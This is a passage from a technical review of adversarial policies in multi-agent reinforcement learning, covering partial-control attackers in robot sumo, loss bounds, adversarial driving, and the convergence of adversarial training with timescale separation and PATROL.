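The proof starts with a single state, where the action probabilities of the mixture and the normal policy differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in total, so the probabilities of the next state also differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Discounting shrinks this difference by a factor of $\gamma$ at each later step, and the sum over steps is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The victim's average reward per step therefore changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ from different actions in the same state and at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from different states, which add up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts average reward per step to value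 and gives the bound on the victim's loss.

Both bounds are correct but useful only for very small budgets. With rewards between 0 and 1, the victim's value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no attack can reduce it by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound on the loss falls below this only if $\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. In a game that rewards only the final result, the victim can lose at most 1, so the budget would have to be below 0.005 at $\gamma=0.9$ and below 0.00005 at $\gamma=0.99$ for the bound to be useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

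A simple argument gives a bound that never exceeds the largest possible loss. Imagine playing the game twice with the same luck, once with the attacker and once without. The two games are identical until the attacker first gets control. Counting steps from 0, the probability that this has not happened by the end of step $t$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}$. Even if the victim earns nothing from the moment of the first takeover, its loss is at most

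$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}\big)=\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

The table compares the bounds.

| $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible loss | Liu and colleagues' bound on the loss | Bound from the first takeover | Bound on the shift in states (largest possible: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
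| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 100 | 4,000 | 96 | 39.6 |

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the better bound still allows the victim to lose 96 percent of its maximum possible return. No bound that depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can improve on this, because the loss equals the bound in a game where the victim normally earns 1 at every step and a single hostile action permanently ends all rewards.

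Liu and colleagues conclude from their bound that an attacker needs a sufficiently large budget to do serious damage, unlike an attacker on an image classifier. This holds for short games, but in a long game, controlling one step in 200 already counts as "sufficiently large" under the theorem. Whether such an attacker does much harm depends on how well the victim can recover after an attacked step, which only an experiment on the particular game can show.

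### Partial control in robot sumo

Liu and colleagues ran such experiments with budgets from 0.2 to 1 in RoboSumo, which simulates sumo matches between multi-legged robots modelled on ants, bugs and spiders. At a budget of 0.2, the bound on the loss is informative only for discount factors below 0.6, and the bound on the shift in states only for those below 0.83. Reinforcement learning for robots typically uses discount factors close to 1, so the support for partial control in these games comes from the experiments rather than the bounds.

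They first compared an attacker with a budget of 0.2 to one with full control that won equally often. The limited attacker caused much smaller shifts in the distributions of the parts of the victim's observation that varied most. They then measured the shift for budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 in three games, using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Full control caused a clearly larger shift than the limited attacks. Two other measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance, led to the same conclusion. An earlier version of the work, *Controllable Attack and Improved Adversarial Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the limited attacker as more efficient because it gets the same win rate with a smaller disturbance.

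By a rough measure in the appendix, limiting the attacker made a difference in only one of the three games. The appendix lists the ten most important features of the victim's observation, ranked by how much they vary, under normal play and under each attack. In the match between bugs, the limited attack left eight of the normal ten on the list, and the full attack left five. Each attack left six in the spider match and nine in the ant match.

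An attacker with less control also wins less often. Against victims with no special defence, attackers with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 scored 0.59, 0.78 and 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is an even match. An ablation in the appendix, which varied $\varepsilon$ and kept the other settings fixed, showed the same trade-off between stealth and win rate. An attacker with full control normally wins far more often than one with a small budget, so the one that Liu and colleagues matched to a budget of 0.2 for the comparison at equal win rates was probably not at its strongest. The comparison supports the claim that a limited attacker can win a given number of games less conspicuously, but not that an attacker can become stealthy and still win 90 percent of its games.

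Liu and colleagues did not test whether human observers or a program could detect the attacker. They measured distributions and published animations of the matches. An agent that behaves normally most of the time should produce a smaller average shift, but it may still be easy to detect. If the normal policy would never choose the attacker's actions and $\varepsilon=0.2$, an observer who can see the agent's actions has about a 99 percent chance of noticing at least one of them within 20 steps. Liu and colleagues argue that agents in many real systems keep their actions and rewards private. They also prove that the environment's apparent response to the victim's own actions changes no more than the other agent's policy does. A tiny $\varepsilon$ would therefore make the change hard to notice, but a patient victim could measure a difference of up to 0.2 at every step.

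### Disturbing the victim's own actions

Partial control extends an idea from single-agent learning. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained agents to cope with an attacker that interferes with their actions. They studied two versions, both with a budget that can again be written $\varepsilon$. In the probabilistic version, the attacker replaces the agent's action with one of its own with probability $\varepsilon$. In the noisy version, the attacker shifts the action slightly at every step. If the agent chooses $b$ and the attacker chooses $\bar b$, the environment receives $(1-\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon\bar b$.

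For example, suppose the agent wants to steer a car 10 degrees to the right, the attacker wants to steer it 30 degrees to the left, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. In the probabilistic version, the car steers 10 degrees right 90% of the time and 30 degrees left 10% of the time. In the noisy version, it steers 6 degrees right every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic attacker to a sudden push and the noisy one to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its model.

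The two versions also differ in whether the agent may need to randomize. The probabilistic version always has an optimal robust policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one fixed action in each state. Only one of the two actions, the agent's or the attacker's, reaches the environment at each step, so neither side gains by guessing the other's action. In the noisy version the two actions combine, and the agent may have to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors.

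For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that alternates between computing the agent's best policy against the current attacker and improving the attacker by one step. They prove it converges to the unique equilibrium value. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the largest step size, the error shrinks by at least 10 percent per round. The proof assumes a finite set of states and exact calculation at each step, which neural networks do not provide.

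Liu and colleagues use a mixture of the same form, but their victim is another agent in the same environment, so what happens depends on both agents' actions at once. This removes the structure that made the earlier algorithm efficient, so they use a different algorithm that lets the attacker learn faster than the victim.

Action-robust training assumes that disturbances affect the agent through its own actions. This is a reasonable way to model gusts, worn parts and simulator errors, and Tessler and colleagues found that their agents outperformed ordinary ones even without disturbances. But it doesn't cover the attacks that began this line of research. The runner in You Shall Not Pass fell because of what it observed, and learning to recover from disturbances to its own actions offers an agent no obvious protection against unusual observations.

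### Only collisions that a good driver could avoid

Driving allows a more concrete limit. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, had an attacker drive the car in front of a victim on a simulated highway and rewarded it for reducing the gap between them. A car in front can force a crash that no follower could avoid, which would not show a flaw in the follower's driving. They therefore kept the lead car's speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between −6 and 2 metres per second squared, so that every collision would be preventable and count as the victim's mistake.

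A rough calculation supports this. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres (two seconds) apart, on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest that Kuutti and colleagues used. The lead car brakes as hard as it is allowed to, down to its minimum speed. On that road the follower can slow by about 3.9 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by about 14 metres if the follower brakes immediately and by about 32 metres if it reacts a second late. Either way the cars stay well apart, provided that the follower was keeping its distance beforehand.

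The victim had learned to drive by imitating a program that stays two seconds behind the car in front. Kuutti and colleagues then trained it further against attackers, adding a penalty for departing from what the original policy would have done. To test each trained victim, they trained five new attackers against it for 2,500 episodes each and counted the collisions. The table gives the average for the new attackers and the results in ordinary traffic.

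| Training of the victim | Collisions with a new attacker | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Average time gap in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| One fixed attacker, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 21.1 s |
| One fixed attacker | 2,490 | 55 | 3.3 s |
| 1 learning attacker | 1,150 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 5 learning attackers | 456 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 10 learning attackers | 224 | 0 | 2.0 s |
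| 25 learning attackers | 78 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| 50 learning attackers | 320 | 0 | 2.0 s |

The victim that had no collisions drove an average of 585 metres behind the other car, which is safe but useless. With the penalty, training against one fixed attacker made the victim far worse, even in ordinary traffic. Training against several attackers that kept learning worked much better, and using 25 of them reduced collisions by 90 percent. The result for 50 attackers is probably worse because the total training stayed the same, so the victim met each attacker less often.

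The number of collisions during a new attacker's training is an imperfect measure because it depends both on how good the attacker eventually becomes and on how soon it first succeeds. The first success took an average of 245 episodes against the original victim and 1,146 against the best one. An attacker that trains for longer might find more successes.

To set the limit on speed and braking, the designers must know what a competent driver could survive. They can work this out for a highway with one car in front, but a suitable limit is harder to set for a crowded junction, and harder still for a wrestling match. The limit also excludes real road dangers, such as the car in front stopping completely or a car cutting in from another lane. Because the new attackers obeyed the same limits as those used in training, the 90 percent figure does not measure performance against an attacker that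 breaks them.

### An attacker that starts out clumsy

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the victim plays a zero-sum game against an attacker that pushes it around. Training both sides at full strength is unstable and often leaves the victim with a poor policy. Reddi and colleagues kept the attacker's full strength but made it choose poor actions at first. The attacker in their experiments is a force applied to the victim, not another agent with its own body.

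To control how well the attacker plays, they reward it for keeping its actions random as well as for hurting the victim. The attacker then chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-J(s,a)/\tau\big),$$

where $J(s,a)$ is the return the victim can expect after that action and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. If one push leaves the victim with a return of 8 and another leaves it with 10, the attacker picks the more harmful push about 52 percent of the time at a temperature of 20, 73 percent at 2, and 98 percent at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the attacker approaches a best response. Economists call a player who errs in this way boundedly rational, and a balance between two such players is a quantal response equilibrium.

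Training begins with a high temperature, so the attacker acts almost at random and the victim can learn its task. The method then lowers the temperature as far as it can while the victim's return stays above a threshold the researchers set. If the victim starts to fail, the temperature stops falling or rises again.

On 15 simulated control tasks, Reddi and colleagues compared this method with four other ways of training against an attacker and with ordinary training without one. They then trained a new attacker against each finished victim. Under these new attacks, victims trained with the rising level of skill scored 4 percent higher than victims from ordinary training. Victims from the other four methods scored 6 to 18 percent lower than those from ordinary training, as one would expect if strong attackers had kept them from learning the task. When the researchers changed the mass and friction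 in the simulator, with no attacker present, the new method scored 49 percent higher than ordinary training, and the others ranged from 3 percent lower to 20 percent higher.

One of the four rival methods used the same kind of schedule but raised the attacker's maximum force instead of its skill. Against new attackers, it scored 15 percent lower than ordinary training, so a gradual start alone does not explain the improvement. In a maze where the attacker blew wind at a four-legged robot, though, the force-based method was the only rival that sometimes reached the goal in winds stronger than those in training. The robot trained against an attacker of rising skill learned to brace one leg against the ground, and it withstood winds four times as strong as in training.

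*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) also makes the environment harder in stages, by adjusting how tightly it restrains the attacker. It models training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds, as happens when an attacker studies a frozen victim. The method did better than ordinary training and an earlier robust method on one single-agent task and one multi-agent task.

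These schedules do not narrow the range of threats, since the attacker ends up at nearly full skill. They assume that practice against a clumsy attacker prepares the victim for a skilled one. This is plausible for pushes, because random and deliberate pushes call for the same kind of recovery, but less certain for an opponent with its own body. The runner in You Shall Not Pass hardly ever lost to opponents that moved at random, so the early stages of such a schedule would have taught it little about an attacker that wins while lying on the floor.

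### Partners that may not sabotage

In cooperative games, an unlimited attacker can easily succeed by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) calls this self-sabotage, because the attacker acts against its own interest in the underlying game. The small game below is modelled on the paper's example. The victim picks a row, its partner picks a column, and both receive the number shown.

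| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner rewarded for lowering the victim's return always picks E. The victim then gets −1 whether it plays A or B, so it learns nothing from training with this partner.

Lauffer and colleagues also require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the victim might have. This rules out E, because C or D always gives a higher reward. If the victim plays A, the worst partner still allowed picks D, which is a best response to B. The victim gets 0 and can improve by playing B more often. Training ends with the victim choosing A and B equally often, which gives it an average reward of 0.5 with any partner who meets the requirement.

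Checking the requirement directly is difficult because it involves every policy that a partner could have. Their algorithm, rational policy gradient, builds the requirement into the training. The attacker trains with a helper, called a manipulator, and learns only to earn as much as possible with it. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the attacker learns a policy that harms the victim when the two meet. It calculates how its behaviour will change the attacker's next few learning steps and adjusts in the direction that hurts the victim most. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator. In a game like the one above, the manipulator would play B, the attacker would learn to answer with D, and D would then fail against a victim that plays A.

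The attacker may harm the victim only because it has never met a partner like the victim and so behaves erratically. To reduce this risk, the attacker also plays some training games with the victim, but these have little weight in its learning. Lauffer and colleagues report that their methods prevented self-sabotage and produced more robust agents than earlier methods in several popular cooperative games.

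The rationality requirement has no effect in a zero-sum game, because the strongest attacker is already a best response to the victim. The blocker that lies on the floor in You Shall Not Pass is therefore rational in this sense, even though its behavior looks odd.

Whether the limit is appropriate depends on which partners the victim will meet. It suits an unfamiliar partner who wants the task to succeed but has learned different habits, such as a person working alongside a robot. It excludes a hijacked teammate, who has good reason to pick E. A victim trained only with rational partners gets no practice at noticing that a teammate has turned against it or at limiting the damage.

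Restricting the attacker's goal can leave a team unprepared for some failures, even when sabotage is allowed. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that most training for cooperative teams uses attackers that minimize the team's expected return, and that such attackers may never produce the failures caused by teammates losing track of each other. Their attacker targets coordination by directly altering observations and actions. It repeatedly splits the team into two groups and measures how much one group's actions reveal about what the other observes and does. It then blanks out the most revealing inputs and changes actions so that the groups depend on each other less. Teams trained this way performed better than teams trained with earlier methods under several kinds of attack, and also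 when some teammates were missing.

This attacker also has a budget, a fixed number of inputs that it blanks out for each affected agent. In one StarCraft II example, Lee and colleagues set the budget to 35 inputs, exactly enough to hide all seven teammates from the eighth agent. They could choose this number because they knew which inputs described the teammates. The right budget would be much harder to find if the agent received a camera image instead.

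## Adversarial training and whether it converges

The simplest defence against an adversarial policy is to fine-tune the victim against it. The developer unfreezes the victim's network and continues training it with the attacker as the opponent.

Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the runner from You Shall Not Pass. One copy trained only against the attacker. The other trained against either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game. The attacker's win rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 against both copies. The copy that had trained only against the attacker forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. The other copy forgot less, but it lost 57 percent of games against the ordinary blocker, compared with 48 percent for the original runner.

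Gleave and colleagues then froze each copy and trained a new attacker against it. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had before fine-tuning, and they also beat the original runner. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without contact.

Gleave and colleagues see some progress in this, since fine-tuning seems to have stopped attackers from winning by confusion alone. They may be right, but the evidence comes from one runner in one game. The new attackers also succeed against the original runner, which suggests that it already had a second weakness and that training against the first attacker did not fix it.

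Other results on retraining are mixed. Guo and colleagues reported in 2021 that victims retrained against their attackers became more resistant. But Kuutti and colleagues found that one of their driving victims crashed far more often after training against a single fixed attacker. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that retraining protects a victim only from the attacker it trained with. Anyone can get around the defence by training another attacker against the retrained victim.

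The developer could repeat the process, training a new attacker after each round of fine-tuning and then fine-tuning again. According to *PATROL*, this is not guaranteed to converge even in simple two-player zero-sum games, and in experiments it converged poorly and left victims open to attack.

### Why the two sides can go in circles

In adversarial training, both the attacker and the victim learn. The developer can freeze each in turn while the other learns, or update both at the same time. Either way, the victim may never become robust, and a very small game can show why.

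In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The victim wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ be the probability that the victim shows heads minus the probability that it shows tails, and let $y$ be the same difference for the attacker. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the victim's expected payoff is $xy$. An attacker who knows $x$ can reduce that payoff to $-|x|$ by always showing the side the victim shows less often. The victim's exploitability is therefore $|x|$, and the only policy that can't be exploited is $x=0$, which shows heads and tails with equal probability.

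Suppose both players improve by small gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time. The victim raises $xy$ and the attacker lowers it:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding these equations cancels the cross terms and gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The pair spirals outward, moving farther from the equilibrium at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, a pair that starts 0.1 from the equilibrium reaches a distance of 1 after about 460 steps. Since $x$ and $y$ must stay between −1 and 1, the pair keeps circling near those limits, and the victim's exploitability swings between roughly 0 and 1 for as long as training continues.

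Taking turns stops the policies from spiraling outward but doesn't make them converge. If the attacker updates first and the victim responds to the attacker's new policy, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant, so the pair of policies stays on the same closed curve. If the players make complete best responses instead of small steps, both keep switching between heads and tails, and the victim is fully exploitable at every stage.

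Liu and colleagues found the same failure in rock-paper-scissors. They tried gradient steps and complete best responses, each with both simultaneous and alternating updates. None of the four combinations brought the victim's exploitability close to zero.

One remedy is to average the victim's policies over the course of training. In matching pennies, the values of $x$ around a full circle average to about zero, which is the safe policy. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) explains that averaging works for games with a single simultaneous move because of their convexity. A game with several states lacks this property, since changing a policy also changes which states the players reach. The average of several policies may therefore be a bad policy.

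Another remedy is the extragradient method, in which both players compute where the next gradient step would take them, measure the gradient there, and apply it from their current position. In matching pennies, each step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is less than 1, so the pair spirals inward. Daskalakis and colleagues also saw the method converge in small games with several states, but they could not prove that it always does. They showed that the condition existing proofs depend on fails even in a simple game with one state.

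### An attacker that learns faster

The circling stops if the attacker plays a complete best response before each small step by the victim. In matching pennies the attacker then chooses $y=-1$ when $x$ is positive and $y=1$ when $x$ is negative, so every step moves the victim toward zero by $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $x=0.85$, the victim moves through 0.75, 0.65 and so on down to 0.05, then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. It always ends up within one step size of 0, so its exploitability is at most $\eta$. The attacker keeps switching between heads and tails, but this doesn't matter because only the victim needs to be robust.

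This asymmetry also appears in older work. Daskalakis and colleagues credit Anne Condon with showing in 1990 that, in a simple class of stochastic games, two players who both keep switching to best responses can cycle. If only one of them does so while the other improves its policy gradually, the process converges.

Liu and colleagues turn the idea into a defence. They want the victim policy with the lowest exploitability against an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$. With $\hat\pi_\alpha$ and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ again standing for the agent's normal policy and the attacker's, this exploitability is

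$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)=-\min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha}V_\rho\big(\pi_\nu,\,(1-\varepsilon)\hat\pi_\alpha+\varepsilon\tilde\pi_\alpha\big).$$

Ordinary gradient descent works poorly on this function because the minimization inside it can create kinks. In matching pennies, the function is $|x|$, which has a kink at the safe policy. Liu and colleagues therefore solve the minimization first and then compute the victim's gradient as if the attacker's policy were fixed.

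Their first algorithm repeats two operations. The attacker computes a complete best response to the current victim. The victim then takes one gradient step against that attacker:

$$\pi_\nu^{t+1}=\mathcal P\Big(\pi_\nu^t+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_\nu}V_\rho\big(\pi_\nu^t,\,(1-\varepsilon)\hat\pi_\alpha+\varepsilon\tilde\pi_\alpha^t\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal P$ replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities, because the step can produce negative values or values that don't sum to 1.

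This takes a lot of computation in a large game. If every victim update required training a new attacker from scratch, and each attacker took the eight hours that Gleave and colleagues needed, a thousand updates would take 11 months.

The second algorithm avoids the extra computation by having both players take one gradient step at a time, with a much larger learning rate for the attacker. The victim changes slowly enough that the attacker stays close to a best response throughout. Researchers call this timescale separation.

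Matching pennies shows how far apart the learning rates need to be. Giving the attacker a higher learning rate than the victim does not remove the cycle alone, but it makes the victim's $x$ swing less. The attacker quickly reaches its limit of −1 or 1 and pushes the victim back before $x$ has gone far. For small learning rates, $x$ ends up swinging between about $-\sqrt{\eta_\nu/\eta_\alpha}$ and $\sqrt{\eta_\nu/\eta_\alpha}$, where $\eta_\nu$ is the victim's learning rate and $\eta_\alpha$ is the attacker's. Equal rates allow the full swing from −1 to 1. If the attacker learns 100 times as fast as the victim, the swing shrinks to about 0.1 on either side of zero, and at 10,000 times as fast it shrinks to about 0.01.

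Both algorithms treat training as a Stackelberg game in which the victim leads and the attacker follows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* also builds this order of moves into its policy updates.

### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that both algorithms lead to the most robust victim policy. For any accuracy $\delta>0$, after enough iterations $T$,

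$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t)\;\le\;\min_{\pi_\nu}\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_\nu)+\delta.$$

The first algorithm uses a learning rate for the victim proportional to $\delta$, and its number of iterations is $1/\delta^2$ times a polynomial in the size and difficulty of the game. In the second, the victim's learning rate is proportional to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's to $\delta^4$. The theorem gives the second algorithm's number of iterations only as polynomial in $1/\delta$, but the lemma behind it implies that the number grows in proportion to $1/\delta^{10}$. Ignoring constants, an error of $\delta = 0.1$ would require learning rates of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$ and ten billion iterations. Halving the error would require about a thousand times as many iterations.

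The proof relies on a property called gradient domination, which means that when one player's policy is fixed, any policy of the other player that no small change can improve is a best response. Daskalakis and colleagues had already shown that this property holds, and that training with two learning rates converges, when players have full control of their agents.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to partial control by rewriting the game. They build the normal policy's share of control into the transition function $P$:

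$$P^{\mathrm{mix}}(s'\mid s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)=(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi_\alpha(a'\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_\nu,a')+\varepsilon\,P(s'\mid s,a_\nu,a_\alpha).$$

They change the reward in the same way. The attacker has full control in the rewritten game, so the earlier argument applies to any budget.

The figure of $1/\delta^2$ for the first algorithm looks too optimistic. Daskalakis and colleagues put the rate for gradient steps against exact best responses at $1/\delta^4$. The difference comes from one inequality in Liu and colleagues' proof, which bounds the victim's remaining exploitability by a constant times the squared length of the gradient of a smoothed version of the victim's worst-case value. Matching pennies is a counterexample. Close to the safe policy, the exploitability is $|x|$ and the smoothed gradient has length $2|x|$. The squared length is $4x^2$, which is far smaller than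 $|x|$ when $x$ is small, so no constant can make the inequality hold. The inequality does hold with the length in place of its square, and the same proof then gives $1/\delta^4$, with a learning rate proportional to $\delta^2$. Convergence is slower than claimed but still polynomial, so the main conclusion still holds.

The guarantee covers the average exploitability of the policies that the victim passes through during training, but not the exploitability of the last one, so Liu and colleagues pick one of the policies at random as the output. No policy can be less exploitable than the minimum, so at most a tenth of them can exceed it by $10\delta$ or more, but the developer could still draw one of those. Liu and colleagues say that existing regularization techniques would extend the result to the last policy.

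This is still stronger than the result with equal learning rates. In matching pennies with equal rates, the average policy may be safe even though nearly every policy during training is exploitable. With timescale separation, most of the individual policies are close to the best possible.

### What the theorem assumes

Each player's policy must be a table with a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state. The state and action sets must be finite, and both players must see the state.

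Liu and colleagues also assume exact gradients, which require knowing the game's rules and both policies. In practice, learners estimate gradients from the games they play. Daskalakis and colleagues cover estimated gradients, but their bound on the number of games grows as $1/\delta^{12.5}$. They set the two learning rates proportional to $\delta^{10.5}$ and $\delta^6$, and both players have to take some random actions to keep exploring. They say they did not try to find the best exponents.

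Their version also requires the players to agree in advance on who learns faster. This is awkward for players who learn independently, but in adversarial training one developer runs both sides and can set both learning rates.

The theorem also makes an assumption about how easily training reaches the important states. A policy gradient weights each state by how often the game visits it, so a learner gets no information about states that its current play never reaches. The theorem accounts for this with the minimax mismatch coefficient, which is based on the ratio $d(s)/\rho(s)$. Here $d(s)$ is how often the game visits state $s$ when one player plays a best response to the other's policy, and $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting there. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take across states and policies, if the responding player chooses whichever best response keeps the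 ratio smallest.

The number of iterations grows with this coefficient, so the coefficient has to be finite. That requires training games to sometimes start in every state that such a pair of policies would reach. Chess always starts from the same position, so every later position has a starting probability of zero, the coefficient is infinite, and the theorem provides no guarantee. A developer with a simulator can avoid this problem by starting training games from many different positions.

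The condition is weaker than some alternatives, such as concentrability, an older condition that considers every pair of policies. Daskalakis and colleagues construct a five-state game in which one state is reachable only if a player makes a move that no best response would include. Their coefficient is finite even if the game never starts in that state, while concentrability is infinite.

Even when every assumption holds, the bounds are too large to be useful as estimates. One term in the proof for the first algorithm contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^7$, which is $10^{14}$ at a discount factor of 0.99.

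### Why neural networks fall outside it

With a tabular policy, a learner can change its behaviour in one state without affecting the others. In a neural network, each weight affects behaviour in many states, so improving the policy in one state can make it worse in another. Gradient domination can then fail, and the victim may settle on a policy that no small change of weights improves, even though a very different policy would be much more robust. The attacker may also get stuck at a local optimum, in which case the victim trains against an opponent far from a best response.

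A robot's joint positions also vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and the bounds depend on the number of states. Daskalakis and colleagues left even linear function approximation, a much simpler way of sharing information between states than a neural network, to future work. Liu and colleagues call tabular policies a first step toward more complex ones. They also cite a result that finding even a local equilibrium is computationally hard in general problems of this type, so a proof for neural networks would probably need some special structure to replace what the tables provide.

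The theorem gives a reason to let the attacker learn faster, but whether this works with neural networks is a question for experiments.

### Kuhn poker and robot sumo

Liu and colleagues first tested both algorithms in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting. The game is small enough for a computer to find the attacker's exact best response by searching every possible course of play. They trained the victim's policy, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, using two gradient methods, A2C and regret policy gradient.

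Training against exact best responses converged fastest, reached the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. Training with two learning rates came close when the attacker's rate was large enough relative to the victim's, and did better than training with equal rates.

The Kuhn poker experiment violates several of the theorem's assumptions, because the victim is a network, each player's card is hidden from the other, and no hand starts halfway through the betting. The benefit of a faster attacker therefore extends somewhat beyond what the theorem covers, though only to another tiny game.

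RoboSumo is a harder test, since its robots have many joints that move continuously and nobody can compute an exact best response. Liu and colleagues compared training at two learning rates with training at a single rate, self-play, and fictitious play, in which each player trains against a mixture of its opponent's past policies. They ran each method for 30 million steps. With a single rate, the victim's score kept oscillating and its gradients stayed large, while with two rates the score settled quickly.

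Training curves can be smooth even when the victim is not robust, because training can stabilize against a weak attacker. Liu and colleagues therefore froze each finished victim and trained new attackers against it for 20 million steps, with budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The attackers scored lowest against victims trained with two learning rates.

The test is demanding in one respect, because the new attackers trained for two-thirds as long as the victims, a far larger share than in the attacks of Gleave and colleagues. But the victims' short training may also make the comparison unfair to self-play. The victims in the MuJoCo games had more than 20 times as many steps of self-play as any victim here, so the result does not show that two learning rates would beat self-play at its usual length.

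The defence also requires the developer to choose a budget for training without knowing how much control a real attacker will have. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of three training budgets and three attack budgets. The table shows the attacker's score, which is its win rate plus half its tie rate, so lower numbers mean a more robust victim.

| Budget in the victim's training | Attacker's budget 0.3 | Attacker's budget 0.7 | Attacker's budget 1 |
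|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Training for the attacker's actual budget gives the best result in every column, but training for the wrong one is still much better than no defence. Underestimating the budget does more harm than overestimating it. A victim trained for a budget of 0.3 loses 0.71 against an attacker with full control, compared with 0.50 for a victim trained for full control. Overestimating adds only 0.06 to the loss, since the victim trained for full control loses 0.44 instead of 0.38 against the weakest attacker. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's budget should therefore train for a high one.

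Another advantage of full control is that the developer doesn't need to know how the other agent usually behaves, because its normal policy doesn't enter the calculation.

The score of 0.50 at full control is about as good as a defence can get if the two robots have identical bodies, because an attacker in a symmetric game can always score at least 0.5 by playing an equilibrium policy. The robots did have identical bodies in the three matches where Liu and colleagues measured stealth. But like any result from a trained attacker, the figure is only a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could score.

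### PATROL and the search for an equilibrium

Guo and Wu, who had led two of the attacks on MuJoCo robots in 2021, later worked on a defence. *PATROL* considers a company that releases a computer opponent for a game, which players can attack by training policies against it. The company can't alter the game to suit its agent, doesn't know the attack in advance, and can't interfere with the attacker's training. It may update its agent from time to time after many losses.

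Guo and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium between the victim and the attacker because, in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees the victim at least its value of the game against any opponent. No other policy can guarantee more, since an attacker playing its own equilibrium policy would limit the victim to at most that value.

To find the equilibrium, Guo and colleagues adapt an existing perturbation-based optimization method. They prove that training approaches the equilibrium in the limit, even in games whose value is neither convex nor concave. They tested the method in games ranging from small payoff tables to MuJoCo and StarCraft II. They report that it found equilibria more reliably than self-play and fictitious play, and that the victim agents it trained resisted known attacks much better and also played better when not under attack.

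"Provable" in the paper's title refers to convergence in the limit. This does not bound how exploitable a policy is after any finite amount of training, and every real victim stops training at some point. The theorem of Liu and colleagues does give a finite number of steps, but only in the tabular case and with enormous constants. In practice, someone who trains a neural network with either method still has to attack it to find out how robust it is.

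The lower bound also depends on the game. If the rules favour the attacker, the victim's equilibrium value is low and even the most robust victim loses often. For example, if the best possible runner could win only 20 percent of games against a perfect blocker, it would satisfy the guarantee while losing 80 percent.

A developer who only wants to protect the victim also doesn't need a full equilibrium, in which the attacker can't be exploited either. Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's half of a Nash equilibrium has the lowest possible exploitability, so both approaches lead to an equally robust victim. In matching pennies, training against best responses makes the victim safe while the attacker is still switching between heads and tails.

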